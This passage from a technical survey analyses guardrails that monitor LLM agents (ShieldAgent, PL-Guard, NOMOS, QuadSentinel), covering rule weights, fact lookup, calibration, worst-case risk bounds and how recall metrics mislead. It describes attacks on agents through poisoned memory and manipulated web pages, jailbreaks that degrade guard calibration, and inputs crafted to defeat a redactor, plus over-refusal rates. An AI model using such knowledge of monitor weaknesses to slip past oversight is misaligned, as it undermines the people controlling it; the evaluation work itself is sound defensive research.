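A low weight is also a poor remedy for a rule that is wrong in only some cases. Suppose a prohibition is right nine times out of ten and wrongly blocks a permitted exception the tenth time. Lowering its weight until the exception passes also lets some of the nine real violations pass. The rule needs a condition that describes the exception. For a rule that is wrong every time, like the ban on payment requests in NOMOS, training could reduce the weight to almost zero, but deleting the rule has the same effect and leaves a record that people can read.

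Weights can still help find such rules. If training on good labels pushes a prohibition's weight towards or below zero, someone should check that rule against the policy text before the guardrail is used.

### Absolute weights for critical rules

Richardson and Domingos allow an MLN to combine absolute formulas with formulas that have finite weights. Any world that breaks an absolute formula has a probability of zero. If the GitLab prohibition is absolute and the mistaken permission has a weight of 3, the world with the unauthorised deletion is impossible. The difference in the two-world comparison is then −1, and no finite weight in favour of the deletion can change it. A program can get the same result by checking the absolute rules first and weighing the others only if the action passes.

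This also solves the problem with the tolerance. With ε = −0.1, an agent may still break minor rules whose total weight is small, but not the absolute ones. Training has to keep the weights of the absolute rules fixed, or one mislabelled example could start to lower them.

Someone must choose which rules are critical and read those closely, because soft rules can't outweigh a translation error in a rule with absolute weight. For example, if "customer_request IMPLIES delete" were absolute, the network would treat not deleting after a customer request as impossible, even if soft rules prohibited the deletion. A short list of critical rules is more practical to review, since reading 20 rules is far less work than reading the 1,080 in ShieldAgent's benchmark.

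Absolute rules can also contradict each other. If one forbids a deletion and another requires it, both worlds have a probability of zero and the formula divides zero by zero. A designer has to decide beforehand how to handle this case. For a deletion, the obvious choice is to block it and ask a person, since the file can still be deleted later.

If physical rules were absolute, they could reveal errors in the recorded facts, which they can't do in the two-world comparison. For example, if private files must be red but the recorded facts say that a file is private and not red, the worlds with and without the deletion are both impossible. The guardrail then can't judge the action and should look up the facts again.

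## How the facts are established, and what happens when they are uncertain

ShieldAgent needs a value for every state predicate in the circuit before it can compare two worlds. For the GitLab deletion rule, it has to find out from a web page and a record of earlier steps whether the file is confidential and whether the user is authorised. Language models do most of this work, and their mistakes carry over into the verdict.

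### How ShieldAgent looks up facts

ShieldAgent works from the agent's proposed action, its current observation and the history of the run. For a web agent, an observation includes a screenshot and an accessibility tree, which is a compact outline of the elements on the page. The algorithm that Chen and colleagues print has six steps:

1. ShieldAgent extracts the action predicate, such as *delete_data*, from the agent's output and retrieves the rule circuit for it.
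2. For each rule in the circuit, it retrieves records of how it checked similar rules before.
3. A language model uses these records as examples and writes a *shielding plan*, a list of steps for finding the truth values the rule needs.
4. ShieldAgent carries out the steps and turns the results into true or false. If a predicate still has no value, the model writes another plan.
5. Once all the rule's predicates have values, generated code checks whether the rule holds.
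6. After the last rule, ShieldAgent compares the worlds with and without the action, and returns a label, the violated rules and an explanation.

A plan can use four operations. *Search* lists the items in the history that match a query. *Binary-Check* answers a yes-or-no question. *Detect* sends content to moderation services, which label harmful text, images, video or audio. *Formal Verify* runs the code that checks a rule. For Search and Binary-Check, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two small models that accept both images and text. For the deletion, a plan might search the history for messages that grant permission, check whether any of them covers this file, and check whether the page marks the file as confidential.

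ShieldAgent has two kinds of memory. The short-term memory caches the current run so the models don't reprocess it at every step, and ShieldAgent empties it after the check. The long-term memory keeps workflows that succeeded, for use in step 2. With these, ShieldAgent needs about 10 calls to GPT-4o and a little over 30 seconds per trajectory, compared with about 30 calls and 75 to 80 seconds when GPT-4o checks every rule in turn.

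When ShieldAgent first finds a predicate's value, it stores the value and reuses it for later rules. This saves work and keeps the rules consistent with one another, but a single misreading affects every rule that contains the predicate.

The loop in step 4 also has no exit for a fact that nobody can establish. If the history contains no message about permission, *authorised* will probably be set to false, which is cautious. But setting *confidential* to false for lack of evidence is lax, because the deletion rule then doesn't apply to the file.

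### What the formal step proves

Suppose a Binary-Check model mistakes a colleague's remark for the owner's permission and sets *authorised* to true. Formal Verify then correctly deduces from this false premise that the deletion breaks no rule. Yu and colleagues' gate makes such mistakes less likely because it accepts only tool results and the user's own messages as facts.

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) states formally that a gate's guarantees hold only relative to the predicates it receives. Ray's example is an assistant that handles email and payments under three policies. A program can check exactly whether transfers to one recipient exceed a daily cap, and whether the assistant sends anything after the user revokes access. The third policy forbids emailing personal data to unapproved recipients, and only a fallible judge can decide whether a text contains personal data.

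ShieldAgent's results also suggest that establishing the facts can be harder than applying the rule. Of the seven risk categories in its benchmark, its accuracy was lowest for hallucination, at 85.5% in tests with attacks on the agent and 86.7% with attacks through web pages. The sample rule for that category is as simple as the deletion rule: if information is inconsistent with its source, the agent must not send it to the user. But Chen and colleagues say that checking for inconsistency often requires knowledge from outside the policy.

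### What rounding loses

When a model's judgment is reduced to "true" or "false", later steps treat a fact it is 55% sure of the same as one it is 99% sure of. Solko-Breslin and colleagues show how the discarded uncertainty can accumulate. In their example, an agent is about to send an outside service some text that draws on two earlier messages, and the policy forbids the call if either message contains proprietary information. A classifier puts the probability of that at 45% for one message and 25% for the other. With a threshold of 50%, both round to false and the call goes through. But the chance that at least one message is proprietary is 59% if the two are independent, and it could be as high as 70%.

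*Probabilistic logic programming* keeps the probabilities until the end. ProbLog, the language that PL-Guard uses, is a standard example. A ProbLog program has ordinary logical rules and a list of facts with probabilities, such as "0.1::burglary". *Inference and Learning in Probabilistic Logic Programs using Weighted Boolean Formulas* (Fierens, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2013) treats each fact as independently true with its stated probability. Every combination of true and false facts gives an ordinary logic program, in which a conclusion is true if the rules derive it and false otherwise. The probability of a conclusion is the total probability of the combinations in which it is true.

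In one ProbLog example, a house alarm goes off if there is a burglary (10% likely) or an earthquake (20% likely). A neighbour, John, has a 70% chance of hearing the alarm, and calls if he does. The alarm goes off with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28, so John calls with probability 0.28 × 0.7 = 0.196. ProbLog can also reason backwards from evidence. If John has called, the probability of a burglary rises from 10% to (0.1 × 0.7) / 0.196, or 35.7%.

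A policy rule works the same way. Suppose a deletion violates policy if the file is confidential and the user is not authorised. If the probability that the file is confidential is 0.8 and the probability that the user is unauthorised is 0.3, the probability of a violation is 0.24. A bank might well want to block a deletion with a 24% chance of being a violation, but if each probability is rounded to true or false, the user counts as authorised and no violation is found.

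### PL-Guard

PL-Guard applies ProbLog to a chatbot's answers. A language model first drafts an answer. For each predicate in the policy, a grounding model then reads the request, the draft and a description of the predicate, and has to reply with "True" or "False". Instead of taking the reply, Chatterji and colleagues read off the probabilities that the model gives to the two words and rescale them to add up to 1:

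p = q(True) / (q(True) + q(False))

If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.45 and "False" 0.15, the predicate's probability is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. ProbLog combines these probabilities under two groups of rules. One defines *unsafe compliance*, or helping with a harmful request, and the other defines *over-refusal*, or turning down a harmless one. If the probability of any rule for unsafe compliance exceeds 0.5, PL-Guard recommends refusing or rewriting. If none does but that of a rule for over-refusal does, it recommends a helpful answer. The first model then writes the final answer with these results in its prompt, though it might not follow them.

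PL-Guard acts on the strongest single rule because weak suspicions under the eight rules for unsafe compliance in its main policy would otherwise add up. The drawback is that in cases like the two messages above, if each message had its own rule, the strongest rule would reach only 45% and PL-Guard would allow the call.

Chatterji and colleagues tested PL-Guard on XSTest, a collection of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, many of which sound dangerous. Phi-3, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, wrote and judged the answers, and a separate Qwen model scored the results. The prompt counts in brackets are calculated from the percentages.

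| Method | Unsafe compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 22.0% (44) | 2.0% (5) |
| Policy added to the prompt | 0.0% (0) | 33.2% (83) |
| Model judges the draft against the policy | 6.0% (12) | 5.2% (13) |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% (1) | 14.4% (36) |

Compared with the model judge, PL-Guard prevented 11 more harmful answers and refused 23 more harmless requests. Both took about half a minute per prompt. Chatterji and colleagues left PL-Guard's threshold at 0.5, and a different setting might have brought its results closer to the judge's. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the logic itself made PL-Guard safer.

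Chatterji and colleagues also wrote the policy for XSTest with help from GPT-5.5 and checked it by hand, so it was not translated automatically. They compared four versions of increasing detail. With 4 predicates, unsafe compliance was 2.0% and over-refusal 16.4%. With 16 predicates, the rates were 0.5% and 14.4%, and 24 predicates brought no further improvement. The safety gain is three prompts out of 200, which is too few to show much about how detailed a policy should be. Because XSTest contains only requests and answers, none of these results concern an agent's actions.

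PL-Guard's clearest advantage is that someone can trace a mistake to its source. One unsafe prompt asked how to obtain another person's official record. The grounding model assigned "harmful request" a probability of 0.060 and "harmful response" 0.107, so ProbLog put unsafe compliance at 0.060 × 0.107 = 0.006, and PL-Guard let the answer through. The logic was right given those inputs, but the policy had no predicate for records about third parties. Someone can add one. The answer directed the user to the proper government office, and Chatterji and colleagues consider it arguably harmless.

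### Whether the scores are real probabilities

ProbLog treats a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance that the statement is true. This is right only if the scores are *calibrated*, meaning that about 90% of statements scored 0.9 are true. Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are not calibrated.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured how far off such scores can be in nine guard models, using the same rescaling as PL-Guard. The usual measure, *expected calibration error*, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger bins more weight. A bin where a model averages 95% confidence but is right 80% of the time has a gap of 15 points. On 12 collections of prompts and responses, even the best models had average calibration errors of 14.4% for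 prompts and 11.4% for responses. Several models put most of their predictions above 90% confidence.

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found less reliable confidence scores in Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, even though these guard models were among the most accurate in its comparison. The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant may be part of the cause. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that raw models generally have well-calibrated word probabilities, and that this later training significantly degrades them. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which rewards confident guessing.

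The standard fix is *temperature scaling*, which converts each score to log-odds, divides by a single number T, and converts back. With T = 2, a score of 95% becomes 81%. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, found that all six general-purpose models in a moderation test were overconfident. Fitting one T per model cut their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Scaling doesn't move any score across 50%, so none of the models' labels changed.

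The same repair could change a verdict in PL-Guard, because ProbLog multiplies scores. For example, Phi-3 at first refused to answer the harmless question "How do I blow up a balloon?" The grounding model gave "the response refuses" a score of 0.867 and "the context is benign" a score of 0.621. Their product, 0.54, is above the threshold, so PL-Guard recommended answering. With T = 2, the scores would be 0.72 and 0.56. Their product, 0.40, would be below the threshold, so PL-Guard would leave the refusal in place. A threshold that works with raw scores therefore needs checking again after calibration.

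Temperature scaling also cannot repair a model that is heavily biased toward one answer. In Hu's test, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items. Its calibration error was 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones, and no single T makes it tell the two apart. Ray proves that, for a single decision based on fixed information, each miss rate has a minimum rate of false blocks that no rule, ensemble or wrapper using the same information can beat. ProbLog can make better use of a detector's scores than rounding does, but getting below that minimum requires a better detector.

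### When facts go wrong together

When a violation depends on several facts, the probability of each fact isn't enough to calculate the probability of the violation, even if those probabilities are perfectly calibrated, because the facts may not be independent. Suppose a redaction tool fails to remove sensitive data from 10% of files, and an agent runs it twice on the same file. If the two runs were independent, the chance that both fail would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. But a tool that misses an unusual account number the first time will miss it the second time too, so the chance that both fail is still 10%.

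Solko-Breslin and colleagues object to ProbLog's independence assumption for this reason and calculate the worst case instead. If A has probability a and B has probability b, and nothing else is known, the *Fréchet bounds* give the possible range:

- A and B are both true with a probability between max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b).
- At least one is true with a probability between max(a, b) and min(1, a + b).

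For the balloon, the probability that the response refuses *and* the context is benign is between 0.49 and 0.62. The threshold of 0.5 is in that range, so PL-Guard's recommendation depends partly on the assumption that the two scores are independent, even though one model produced both from the same text.

The main example is an agent that has to send a contractor data from two files. It redacts *a.txt*, merges the result with *b.txt*, copies the merged file and sends the copy. A classifier assigns a probability of 0.9 that *a.txt* is sensitive and 0.2 that *b.txt* is, and redaction fails with probability 0.1. The outgoing file is sensitive if *a.txt* is sensitive and redaction fails, or if *b.txt* is sensitive.

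Under independence, *a.txt* still contains sensitive data after redaction with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Adding *b.txt* raises the risk to 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272. In the worst case, redaction fails only on sensitive files, so the 0.09 becomes min(0.9, 0.1) = 0.1. Sensitive data also never remains in *a.txt* when *b.txt* contains it, so there is no overlap to subtract and the total is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. If the organisation blocks transfers at a risk of 30% or more, it would block this one under the worst-case calculation but allow it under independence.

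The gap is small here, but it can be much larger. *Probabilistic Inference for Datalog with Correlated Inputs* (Wang, Halalingaiah and colleagues, 2025) gives a made-up diagnostic program in which 3% of people have an abnormal heart tracing and 2% have a raised blood marker. If the two were independent, 0.06% of people would have both. But in the program, 90% of patients with chest pain and the raised marker also have the abnormal tracing, so 1.8% of patients with chest pain have both. The estimated probability of heart disease is 0.07% assuming independence, and between 1.5% and 2.1% when the link is included.

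### Finding the worst case

With more files and steps, the worst case is hard to find by hand. Solko-Breslin and colleagues write the problem as a *linear program*, a standard optimisation problem in which the goal and all the constraints are sums. The unknowns are the probabilities of the worlds, which must not be negative, must add up to 1, and must give each fact its known probability. Solving the program gives an assignment that puts as much probability as possible on worlds with a leak. The table compares the independent assignment for the two files with one that reaches this maximum.

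| *a.txt* sensitive | redaction fails | *b.txt* sensitive | Leak | Independent | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes | 1.8% | 0% |
| yes | yes | no | yes | 7.2% | 10% |
| yes | no | yes | yes | 16.2% | 20% |
| yes | no | no | no | 64.8% | 60% |
| no | yes | yes | yes | 0.2% | 0% |
| no | yes | no | no | 0.8% | 0% |
| no | no | yes | yes | 1.8% | 0% |
| no | no | no | no | 7.2% | 10% |
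| **Total with a leak** | | | | **27.2%** | **30%** |

In both columns, *a.txt* is sensitive 90% of the time, redaction fails 10% of the time, and *b.txt* is sensitive 20% of the time. The columns differ only in how these facts combine.

The number of worlds doubles with each added fact, so the exact program soon becomes too slow to run before every tool call. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use a *semidefinite relaxation*, which drops the worlds and keeps only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. These probabilities are enough to express any rule, because a rule can be broken into steps with at most two inputs, and the probability of "A or B" depends only on the probabilities of A, B and both together. For 30 facts, the relaxation solves for 496 numbers instead of more than a billion. It also requires the matrix of these numbers to be *positive semidefinite*, which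 rules out many combinations that no real distribution could produce.

Some impossible combinations remain, so the result is only an upper bound. The soundness theorem establishes that this bound is never below the exact worst case. The proof is that every real distribution satisfies the relaxed constraints, so the relaxation maximises over a set that includes all of them, and enlarging a set cannot lower its maximum. If the relaxed bound is below the organisation's threshold, the exact worst case is too.

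The relaxation can make the bound too high. Suppose *b.txt* has a 20% chance of being sensitive, and an agent makes two copies of it and merges them. The merged file is sensitive exactly when *b.txt* is, so the risk is still 20%. But the printed constraints require only that each copy be sensitive with probability 0.2, not that the copies agree. The relaxation can then count the copies as two separate risks and give a bound of 40%.

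### Where the probabilities come from

The theorem takes the probability of each fact as given. For a tool such as a redactor, Solko-Breslin and colleagues propose running it on N test files with known answers and counting the failures, k. The observed rate k/N may be too low by luck, so they use the upper end of a *Clopper–Pearson interval*. This is the highest failure rate at which k or fewer failures would still occur with a probability of at least α, for example 5%. The formula takes it from a beta distribution:

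u = the (1 − α) quantile of Beta(k + 1, N − k)

With 10 failures in 100 trials and α = 5%, the bound is 16.4%. Using this bound instead of 10% raises the worst case in the file example from 30% to 36.4%. Even a tool that never failed in 100 trials gets a bound of 3.0%. The procedure has at most a 5% chance of producing a bound below the real failure rate, provided the test files resemble the ones the agent will handle.

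A classifier's score for one particular file is harder to bound, because its accuracy depends on the classifier's calibration. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest that the worst-case method also protects against imperfect calibration, but it does so only if the interval they supply for each fact contains the true probability. If the true probability that *b.txt* is sensitive is 0.5 and the classifier gives 0.2 without a margin, the true risk can reach 60% while the method reports 30%.

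*CORA* (2026), a guardrail for agents that operate phones, does not need calibrated scores. It tries different thresholds on a set of past actions with known outcomes and picks the most permissive one that keeps harm within a set limit. With 999 past actions and a limit of 1%, the chosen threshold may let through at most 9 harmful ones. This method, conformal risk control, guarantees that harm stays within the limit on average, however poor the scores are, as long as future actions come from the same mix as the past ones. But because the limit is a share of all proposed actions, a guardrail that blocks nothing also meets it if only 1% of the agent's proposals are harmful.

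An attacker can make all of these numbers wrong. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the policy, the tools and their failure rates, but cannot change those rates. They say that assuming fixed rates is reasonable if the tools receive only trusted inputs or are robust to the changes an attacker can make, and they leave it to others to check whether either condition holds. If an attacker writes account numbers in a form the redactor never recognises, the redactor's failure rate rises to 100%, and the worst case in the file example rises from 30% to 100%.

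For detectors built on language models, there is evidence against the assumption. Liu and colleagues found that WildGuard's calibration error on prompts averaged 14.4% across ordinary collections and was 34.9% on jailbreak attacks, though it still classified the jailbreak prompts well.

### How well the worst-case method performs

Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested the relaxation on 197 shell-command runs from the Intercode benchmark and 377 agent runs from ATBench. They left out runs with more than 12 facts and rules in total because they needed the exact worst case for comparison. They counted a run as unsafe if its exact worst-case risk was above the threshold. The table gives recall on Intercode.

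| Method | Threshold 20% | Threshold 50% | Threshold 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round each fact to true or false | 71.6% | 70.2% | 93.9% |
| Independence, with a random value from each fact's range | 60.0% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| Independence, with the highest value in each fact's range | 95.8% | 83.0% | 93.9% |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The relaxation's precision was also 100% at all three thresholds. The second and third rows differ because each fact had a range of possible probabilities, and the two tests chose values from it differently. In their main comparison, Solko-Breslin and colleagues drew a random value from each range, and they attribute the low recall to the independence assumption. But when they used the upper end of each range in a later test on the same benchmark, most of the shortfall in recall disappeared at two of the three thresholds. Much of the shortfall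 therefore came from choosing values that were too low, and the independence assumption on its own lowered recall by between 4 and 17 points.

Wang and colleagues' system, Praline, also reached 100% recall. Its precision was about 97% to 98% because it sometimes ran out of time and returned a looser bound. Praline took 1.0 seconds per run on Intercode and 7.2 seconds on ATBench, compared with 0.2 and 0.3 seconds for the relaxation. On six larger problems from program security, Praline was faster, taking 0.3 seconds compared with 1.9 for the relaxation.

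These tests show that, on short runs, the relaxation quickly gives results close to those of the exact calculation. They provide little evidence about how often it would stop a real leak, because Solko-Breslin and colleagues generated the classifier ranges and redaction failure rates at random and themselves added the final data transfer to the Intercode runs.

### Three ways to handle dependence

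A Markov logic network, a ProbLog program and the worst-case method can give different risk estimates from the same facts because they fill in missing information about dependence differently.

| | If nobody states a link between two facts | How a designer states one | Two runs of a redactor that fails 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov logic network | The facts are independent | A weighted formula that contains both | 1%, unless a formula links the runs |
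| ProbLog | The facts are independent | A shared fact that both depend on | 1% with a separate fact for each run, 10% with a shared one |
| Worst-case method | Any dependence is possible | A label: positive, negative or independent | At most 10% |

ProbLog can therefore handle the repeated redactor correctly if the programmer writes a single fact, "the redactor cannot handle this file", instead of one fact per run. The independence assumption causes errors when nobody notices that two facts share a cause.

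Fierens and colleagues show that any ProbLog program without variables can be converted into an equivalent Markov logic network, so the network can represent the same dependence, though it is harder to write by hand. Suppose the weights give each run a 10% chance of failing, and a designer adds an absolute formula saying that both runs fail or neither does. The formula removes the worlds where the runs disagree. That leaves two successes, with probability 0.81, and two failures, with probability 0.01, so the chance of failure drops to 0.01 / 0.82, or 1.2%. To get back to 10%, the designer also has to change the other weights. ShieldAgent avoids this problem because its facts have no probabilities.

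Assuming independence can also overstate the risk. If two files each have a 20% chance of being sensitive, and either both are sensitive or neither is, merging them carries a 20% risk, but assuming independence gives 36%. When Solko-Breslin and colleagues declared all the input files in Intercode positively correlated, the method that assumes independence blocked so many acceptable runs at the 20% threshold that its precision fell to 60.6%. The relaxation, which could take the correlation into account, had a precision of 98.2%.

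Without such information, the worst-case method becomes too cautious on long runs. If an agent merges 20 files that are each sensitive with probability 0.05, the worst-case risk is 20 × 0.05, or 100%, compared with 64% under independence. The guardrail would then block every transfer of the merged file unless someone could say how the files are related. The guardrail also requires a model of how each command passes sensitive data along. This is easy to write for a command that copies a file, but Solko-Breslin and colleagues point out that agents often write and run their own scripts, which nobody can model in advance.

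## What rule recall measures

ShieldAgent's best-known result is a "rule recall" of 90.1%, which is the share of broken rules that it names when it checks a run. This figure does not measure the share of a policy document's rules that the system captures, or the share of unsafe runs that it catches. Errors can enter when a model extracts the rules, when it establishes the facts, and when the weights produce a verdict, and rule recall covers only some of these stages.

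### Three recalls for one policy

This literature uses "recall" for three different quantities:

- *Extraction recall* = requirements captured by a rule / all requirements in the document
- *Violated-rule recall* = broken rules that the guardrail names / all broken rules, where a rule counts once for each run that breaks it
- *Unsafe-case recall* = unsafe runs that the guardrail flags / all unsafe runs

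Suppose a company's policy for an office assistant has five requirements:

1. Delete no confidential file without authorisation.
2. Send no confidential file outside the company.
3. Tell the owner after every deletion.
4. Keep no copies of customer data.
5. Change nobody's access rights.

A language model writes correct rules for requirements 1 and 2 and misses the other three. The company then tests the guardrail on four unsafe runs.

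| Run | Requirements broken | Rules the guardrail names | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | yes |
| B | 1 | 1 | yes |
| C | 2 | 1 | yes |
| D | 3 | none | no |

Extraction recall is 2/5, or 40%. The four runs contain five violations, and the guardrail correctly identifies three, so violated-rule recall is 60%. It flags three of the four runs, so unsafe-case recall is 75%. Run C counts as a success for unsafe-case recall, even though the guardrail reports a deletion that never happened and misses the file that left the company.

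If the tester stages violations only of rules the model has extracted, run D drops out of the test. Violated-rule recall then rises to 3/4, or 75%, and unsafe-case recall rises to 100%. The guardrail has not changed, and extraction recall is still 40%.

Violated-rule recall also depends on the averaging method. The example pools all violations, but Chen and colleagues describe their score as the average of a separate recall for each rule. The two methods give different results when agents break one rule far more often than the others. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) checks 456 runs of a telecom agent against 20 rules, and the agent broke one of them, a formatting rule, in 452 runs. That rule could easily outweigh the rest in a pooled score. Counting it would also make nearly every run "unsafe", so a guardrail that flagged everything would look accurate.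 The paper therefore excludes the formatting rule from its violation counts.

### ShieldAgent's benchmark

Chen and colleagues tested ShieldAgent mainly on their own benchmark, ShieldAgent-Bench. They wrote 960 instructions for a web agent in six environments: an online shop, a content management system, a Reddit-style forum, GitLab, a map service, and SuiteCRM, which manages customer data. To get unsafe runs, they attacked the agent either by planting misleading examples in its memory or knowledge base or by manipulating elements of the web pages it visits. Human annotators reviewed every run's label and the policies it violated.

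An appendix table lists 3,110 runs, 1,555 safe and 1,555 unsafe. Of the 3,110, 900 are from GitLab and 320 from the map service. The main text calls all of the runs unsafe, but computing a false positive rate requires safe runs.

The three baselines are GPT-4o with the whole policy in its prompt, GPT-4o checking every rule in turn ("rule traversal"), and GuardAgent. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for attacks on the agent and the second for attacks through web pages.

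| Method | Accuracy | False positive rate | Rule recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the policy | 73.3% / 75.8% | 7.6% / 6.6% | 31.5% / 31.5% |
| Rule traversal | 82.0% / 81.6% | 18.1% / 15.0% | 69.0% / 75.0% |
| GuardAgent | 81.4% / 84.8% | 14.3% / 10.7% | 55.9% / 70.0% |
| ShieldAgent | 90.4% / 91.7% | 5.6% / 4.0% | 87.5% / 92.7% |

The 90.1% is the mean of 87.5% and 92.7%. Unsafe-case recall is not among the published metrics, but it follows from the others if each test has equal numbers of safe and unsafe runs, as the appendix table suggests. Accuracy is then the average of unsafe-case recall and the share of safe runs that pass, so

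unsafe-case recall = 2 × accuracy − (100% − false positive rate)

For ShieldAgent, this gives 86.4% for attacks on the agent and 87.4% for attacks through web pages.

| Method | Unsafe-case recall (calculated, mean of both tests) | Rule recall (mean of both tests) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the policy | 56% | 32% |
| Rule traversal | 80% | 72% |
| GuardAgent | 79% | 63% |
| ShieldAgent | 87% | 90% |

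The baselines identify a smaller share of broken rules than of unsafe runs. GPT-4o with the whole policy flags over half of the unsafe runs but names less than a third of the broken rules, so it often flags a run for the wrong reason or reports only some of the violations. ShieldAgent is the only method whose rule recall is higher than its unsafe-case recall. This could be because rule recall is averaged over rules instead of runs, or because the soft weights allow ShieldAgent to list a rule as violated and still label the action safe.

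An operator who wants to stop harmful actions needs high recall on unsafe cases. An auditor, or an agent that has to correct its behavior after a refusal, also needs to know which rule was involved. ShieldAgent's lead over the baselines is largest in identifying that rule.

### Requirements without a rule

The unsafe runs in ShieldAgent-Bench come from attacks that Chen and colleagues adapted so that the agent would "violate at least one extracted safety policy per instruction". The benchmark is therefore like the test without run D. If GPT-4o overlooked a requirement in the GitLab handbook, no attack was designed to violate it, and the guardrail loses no points for being unable to detect violations of it.

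Such a violation could even improve the guardrail's results. A run counts as safe if it complies with every policy on the list, so a run in which the agent breaks only an unlisted requirement may still be labeled "safe". The guardrail is then scored as correct for letting it pass.

The high rule recall partly supports Chen and colleagues' view that their pipeline is effective at both extracting and verifying rules. ShieldAgent will usually fail to name a broken rule if its formula is reversed or contains a predicate that nobody can check, so the score reflects how usable the extracted rules are. But it cannot show how many requirements the extraction left out, and neither can the comparison with the baselines, because all the methods received the same policy.

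To measure omissions, someone would have to list the handbook's requirements without looking at the extracted rules, then stage a violation of each one. The test would also need to be large. ShieldAgent-Bench has 1,080 rules and 1,555 unsafe runs, so if each run broke one rule, there would be fewer than two runs per rule on average. Average recall over all rules can still be informative, but recall for a single rule would mostly be 0%, 50% or 100%.

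### Checking the headline gains

The ShieldAgent abstract reports an average improvement of 11.3% over earlier methods, while the main text reports 10.2% over rule traversal, which it calls the best baseline. Both appear to be relative gains. ShieldAgent's mean accuracy is 91.05% and rule traversal's is 81.8%, and the difference of 9.25 percentage points is 11.3% of 81.8. The same calculation using only attacks on the agent gives 10.2%.

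However, the most accurate baseline is GuardAgent, not rule traversal. GuardAgent's mean accuracy is 83.1%, so the gain over it is about 8 points. The reported savings of 64.7% in queries and 58.2% in time are also relative to rule traversal, the slowest method, and are smaller relative to GuardAgent.

| ShieldAgent compared with ... | Rule traversal | GuardAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, in percentage points | +9.3 | +8.0 |
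| Accuracy, relative | +11.3% | +9.6% |
| Rule recall, in percentage points | +18.1 | +27.2 |
| Queries to GPT-4o | −64.7% | −27.1% |
| Time per run | −58.2% | −46.4% |

The improvement is still substantial when GuardAgent is the baseline, and it is larger in rule recall. GPT-4o with the whole policy uses far fewer resources than any of the three, making one query and taking about 6.5 seconds per run, a fifth of ShieldAgent's time.

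Chen and colleagues also tested accuracy on three existing benchmarks. The benchmarks supplied only instructions, so they collected the policies and both safe and unsafe runs themselves. ST-WebAgentBench has office tasks with simple safety constraints, VWA-Adv manipulates the text or images that a web agent sees, and AgentHarm has malicious tasks for general agents. False positive rates are in parentheses.

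| Benchmark | GPT-4o with the policy | GuardAgent | ShieldAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-WebAgentBench | 74.1% (4.2%) | 84.0% (6.6%) | 91.1% (4.4%) |
| VWA-Adv | 90.3% (4.2%) | 89.9% (4.4%) | 94.1% (3.4%) |
| AgentHarm | 76.9% (4.4%) | 78.4% (4.1%) | 86.9% (3.9%) |

The paper reports an average gain of 7.4% on these benchmarks, but the printed accuracies give a gain over GuardAgent of 6.6 percentage points, or 7.8% in relative terms. The caption of the detailed AgentHarm table states that the numbers "have been slightly perturbed" by 0.1 in an alternating pattern, without giving a reason. A change that small does not affect the comparison, but published measurements should not be deliberately altered.

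### Compliance while the agent is working

In another experiment, each guardrail checked the agent's actions step by step and gave it feedback so it could adjust. The table shows the share of *successfully completed* tasks in which the agent also complied with the policy.

| Environment | Agent alone | With GuardAgent | With ShieldAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 46.8% | 57.9% | 65.3% |
| Content management | 53.2% | 61.5% | 68.4% |
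| Reddit | 45.9% | 54.8% | 60.2% |
| GitLab | 22.8% | 36.1% | 50.7% |
| Maps | 67.9% | 74.3% | 80.5% |
| SuiteCRM | 36.0% | 40.6% | 55.9% |

ShieldAgent improved compliance in every environment and more than doubled it on GitLab, but the agent still violated the policy in about half of the GitLab tasks it completed under ShieldAgent's supervision. This is much worse than one might expect from a rule recall of 90%. Compliance also requires the guardrail to recognise the violation and the agent to then find a compliant way to finish the task.

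Counting only successful tasks also makes the figures hard to interpret. Suppose an agent completes 100 tasks, 23 in compliance with the policy. If a guardrail then makes 54 of the 77 non-compliant tasks fail, 46 successes remain, and 23 of them are compliant. The compliance rate rises from 23% to 50%, even though the agent completes no more tasks in compliance than before. The guardrail has prevented violations, but the rate doesn't show how much useful work was lost. The share of *all* tasks completed without a violation, which Yu and colleagues report for NOMOS, avoids this problem.

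### Recall in QuadSentinel

Yang and colleagues claim in their abstract that QuadSentinel, the guardrail with Boolean sequents, improves "rule recall", but the recall in their results table is coverage of unsafe cases. A guardrail that blocks an unsafe action gets full credit whichever rule it cites. They also count the underlying model's own refusals as blocks. Their recall is therefore not comparable with ShieldAgent's 90.1%.

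On AgentHarm, QuadSentinel flagged 75 of 88 unsafe tasks (85.2% recall) and 2 of 88 safe ones (a 2.3% false positive rate). In QuadSentinel, a small model makes the first decision, and a stronger model reviews its denials. Replacing the two models with a single referee raised recall to 100%, but the guardrail then blocked 30 of the 88 safe tasks.

The paper reports that QuadSentinel beats ShieldAgent on ST-WebAgentBench by 2.5 percentage points in accuracy and 10.1 in recall. But ShieldAgent's results seem to come from its own paper, not from a new test. Its 91.1% accuracy and 4.4% false positive rate are identical to the figures Chen and colleagues published, as are GuardAgent's 84.0% and 6.6%.

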